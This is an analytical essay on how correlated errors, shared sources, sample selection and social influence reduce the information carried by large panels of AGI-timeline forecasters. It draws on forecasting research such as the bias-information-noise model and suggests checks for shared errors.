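A hundred similar dates for AGI may rest on only a few separate pieces of evidence, because many forecasters read the same papers and each other's posts, and many start from METR's time horizon. Adding more forecasters doesn't correct an error they all share. If a hundred people guess the length of a room by eye, some guess too long and others too short, so the average is usually close. But if they all use the same tape measure and its first ten centimetres have broken off, every answer is ten centimetres too long, and so is the average.

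### How many independent forecasters are in a panel of 300?

The answer depends on how strongly the forecasters' errors are correlated. Suppose each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two people's errors have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller independent group of size

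$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

300 forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as 300/60.8, or about five, independent forecasters. This number never exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, however large the group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such limits "remarkably low".

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters count as | 300 count as | 1,580 count as |
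|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column is the size of the December 2024 AI Impacts sample. Suppose each person's AGI date is typically off by ten years. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, the average of ten people's dates is typically off by 5.3 years and the average of 300 people's dates by 4.5. If the errors were independent, the average of 300 dates would typically be off by 0.6 years.

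Once a panel is large, adding one different forecaster helps more than adding hundreds of similar ones. Doubling the panel from 300 to 600 raises the effective number of independent forecasters by only 0.03, while adding one outsider of ordinary skill, whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, raises it by 1. To get that gain, the organiser would have to give the outsider about 17% of the total weight, because one vote in 301 would hardly change the result.

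Economic forecasts show the same pattern. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that adding more professional forecasters to an average soon stops helping much, and traces this to the average dependence between their errors.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the figure for human crowds at 0.1 to 0.3. Measuring it takes many settled questions, so nobody knows it for AGI dates. It could well be higher, because forecasters' errors have common causes besides shared reading. If a war or a ban delays AGI by ten years, nearly everyone who failed to foresee it will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that shared error.

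*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts into two parts, using every question on which panelists could express their uncertainty. Uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts made up 51%. As an example of that disagreement, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

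This even split suggests that the experts are overconfident. If an expert judges her own uncertainty correctly, its variance $W$ equals the expected squared error of her central forecast. Part of that error is common to all the experts, and only the rest makes them disagree. If $B$ is the variance between experts, the common part is $W - B$, so

$$r = 1 - \frac{B}{W}$$

Since $B$ and $W$ are almost equal, $r$ would be about zero, and the average of several hundred experts would be almost exactly right about the world in 2030 or 2040. That is hard to believe. More likely, the experts' ranges are too narrow. If the true correlation is 0.2, their squared errors will average about 1.3 times what their ranges imply, and if it is 0.5, about 2.1 times. (Some of the disagreement may come from experts reading a question differently, which would make them look more overconfident than they are.)

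### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can lack information, lean consistently in one direction, or react to things that have nothing to do with the outcome. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates these three sources of error. In its example, someone tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters give the probability of two heads.

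| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first toss (more information) | 50% or 0% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 60% or 0% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 50% or 0% | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster gives the right probability on average, but does worse than someone who ignores the tosses and always says 25%.

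For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity $Z^*$ that adds up everything relevant to the outcome. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression $Z$ of this quantity and turns it into a probability. The three components are then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

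The variance of $Z^*$ is set to 1, so information ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.

Nobody observes $Z$ or $Z^*$ directly, but their effects can be estimated from forecasts on many settled questions. If a group's average forecast is higher than the share of events that happen, the group is biased. The more closely its forecasts follow the outcomes, the more information it has. Variation that doesn't follow the outcomes is noise. Satopää and colleagues estimated all three from the US intelligence community's tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. Each comparison between groups used 87 to 191 questions.

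The table compares superforecasters with untrained people who worked alone, on 140 questions. The last column gives the improvement from each component as a percentage of the untrained group's expected Brier score.

| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

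About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, a third from lower bias and a sixth from better information. The value of improving one component depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues averaged over all six orders in which the components could change. They conclude that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through unusually clever readings of the news.

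That conclusion needs some qualification because the model counts overconfidence as noise, so part of the noise reduction may be better judgement of how confident to be. The bias estimates are also imprecise, with a 90% probability that superforecasters were less biased by any amount. Superforecasters also worked in teams, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selecting good forecasters from the effect of letting them talk to each other.

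The model can't yet do the same for AGI dates. Satopää and colleagues describe separating noise from bias for a single event as "difficult, arguably impossible", and AGI is a single event whose outcome isn't known yet. If a panel predicts 2047 and AGI arrives in 2035, the panel may have been biased toward late dates, or AGI may have come surprisingly early.

An analyst could instead fit the model to settled AI questions, but would probably need about a hundred fairly independent ones. In the geopolitical tournament, forecasts on one question had an average correlation of only 0.12 with forecasts on another, but AI benchmarks often improve together because the same new AI systems are tested on all of them. Satopää and colleagues expect a similar problem with economic forecasts. Even a good estimate of bias on benchmarks would apply to AGI only if forecasters are biased in the same way on both.

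### What pooling removes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If accuracy was roughly normally distributed, the median would have placed above about 84% of the participants. Taking the median is a simple calculation that improved accuracy a lot, but the median forecast still didn't beat a rule that continued the current trend.

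Both results make sense if pooling mainly removes noise. If one participant misreads a question and another is in a gloomy mood, their answers have little effect on the median. But most superforecasters expected too little progress on AI, and taking a median can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

Direct tests support this explanation. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied their model to several ways of pooling forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little more.

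The extra bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Noise can push a forecast of 95% down a long way but up by only five points, so a simple average tends to be too close to 50%. Taking the median reduces this problem.

Averaging can also lose information that is spread among forecasters. Suppose half the forecasters in the coin example see only the first toss and the other half see only the second. If both tosses are heads, every forecaster says 50%, so the average is 50%, even though their combined information shows that the answer is yes. Similarly, a panel's median gives the forecast of an AI company employee who has seen unreleased results no more weight than anyone else's.

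Some pooling methods push the average further from 50% to try to recover this information. This makes sense when people reach 70% from separate evidence. If they all reached 70% by reading the same METR report, pushing the group's forecast to 85% counts that report more than once. Satopää and colleagues found that one such method worked well for people who forecast alone, but did worse than one simple kind of average for crowds made up almost entirely of teammates.

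### Who is in each group?

Forecasters may agree because of how their group formed. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest survey drew mainly on its organisers' own audience. Half of its respondents expected HLMI by 2030. We can learn a lot about that audience from this result, but very little about how common the view is among AI researchers.

The AI Impacts surveys invite researchers from a much broader list, but only about 10% replied in the latest round. Suppose 30% of all researchers expect HLMI by 2040, and they are twice as likely as the others to reply. They would then make up 46% of respondents. With 1,580 respondents, the usual margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the published result would look precise but be 16 points too high. Nobody knows whether researchers who expect HLMI early are more likely to reply, and they could be less likely.

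Superforecasters earned their title mostly by answering questions about geopolitics rather than AI. According to Murphy and colleagues, most were in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the intelligence community's forecasting tournament, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open. In the questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed, the status quo changed only about 19% of the time, and untrained forecasters expected too much change. A forecaster could therefore do well by being slow to predict change. This may be one reason why superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the domain experts did in 2022, but nobody has tested it.

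LEAP chose its experts largely for their prominence, to include the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. That is a good reason, but it doesn't select for accuracy. The members of every group described here therefore have a plausible reason to share an error. Because those reasons differ from group to group, agreement between groups is somewhat more informative than agreement within one.

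### Copying or learning?

Forecasters also influence one another after they join a group. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland says he thinks his AGI median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

This may be a result of learning, though a sceptic would call it conformity. People who follow AI closely seek each other out, hear about new results early and test each other's arguments, so someone who joins them may move toward their dates because he is becoming better informed. Astronomers agree about the next eclipse for a similar reason, and their agreement doesn't make their forecasts less credible. The formula for the effective number concerns correlated *errors*, and forecasters who agree on the truth make no such errors.

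There is good evidence that discussing forecasts with others can improve them. The intelligence community's tournament randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams that debated their forecasts. Among those who had received training, team members had a better average Brier score (0.14) than people working alone (0.19). The teams' forecasts had less noise and bias, and more information. But the organisers had warned the teams about groupthink, and team members regularly learned who had been right as questions were settled. People who discuss AGI with friends get much less of that feedback. Without it, their influence on each other can make forecasts worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites earlier research in which seeing other people's predictions made forecasts more correlated and could make the crowd less accurate.

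Lifland's new date partly repeats information already in his friends' dates, whether he copied them or learned something true from them. His 2035 forecast may be better than his 2038 one and still add less when a reader combines it with theirs.

Forecasters who consult AI models may share another source of error. Spiro asked three language models from different companies about 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro measures every model's error from the same outcome, which by itself creates a high correlation. On questions that settle as yes half the time, two programs that picked probabilities at random would have a correlation of 0.75. So the 0.77 can be fairly compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 for people only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

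Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasts moved toward the models' answers after ChatGPT's release, and found no detectable effect beyond a general movement toward the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

### How to check for shared errors

Organisers and readers can test for common sources without knowing when AGI will arrive.

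1. Organisers should record each person's forecast before showing them the group's, and publish the first answers alongside the revised ones. Agreement in the first round is more impressive. On AGI even first answers are partly contaminated, because most participants have already seen other published dates.
2. They should split the results by profession, and preferably also by employer and by how people joined the sample. LEAP's professions hardly differ, so no single profession is driving the median. But economists and computer scientists who rely on the same METR report can still make the same mistake.
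3. They should ask for reasons and group the forecasts by the main evidence behind them. LEAP is well placed to do this, since Murphy and colleagues already have 1.7 million words of explanations from participants.
4. They should check on settled questions whether members of the group usually miss in the same direction.

The third check could change a headline date considerably. Suppose that in a panel of 300, 200 people extend METR's trend and say 2032, 60 reason from how slowly past technologies spread and say 2060, and 40 extrapolate AI revenue and say 2045. The panel's median is 2032, but if an analyst weights the three methods equally, the median is 2045. Equal weighting isn't necessarily right, since one method may be much better than the others. But the 13-year gap shows how much the panel's date depends on how many forecasters use each method.

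Many forecasters can also be wrong together if they use the same method. On the AI Digest survey's revenue question, many respondents extrapolated similar growth rates, and the median of more than a hundred forecasts was far too low.
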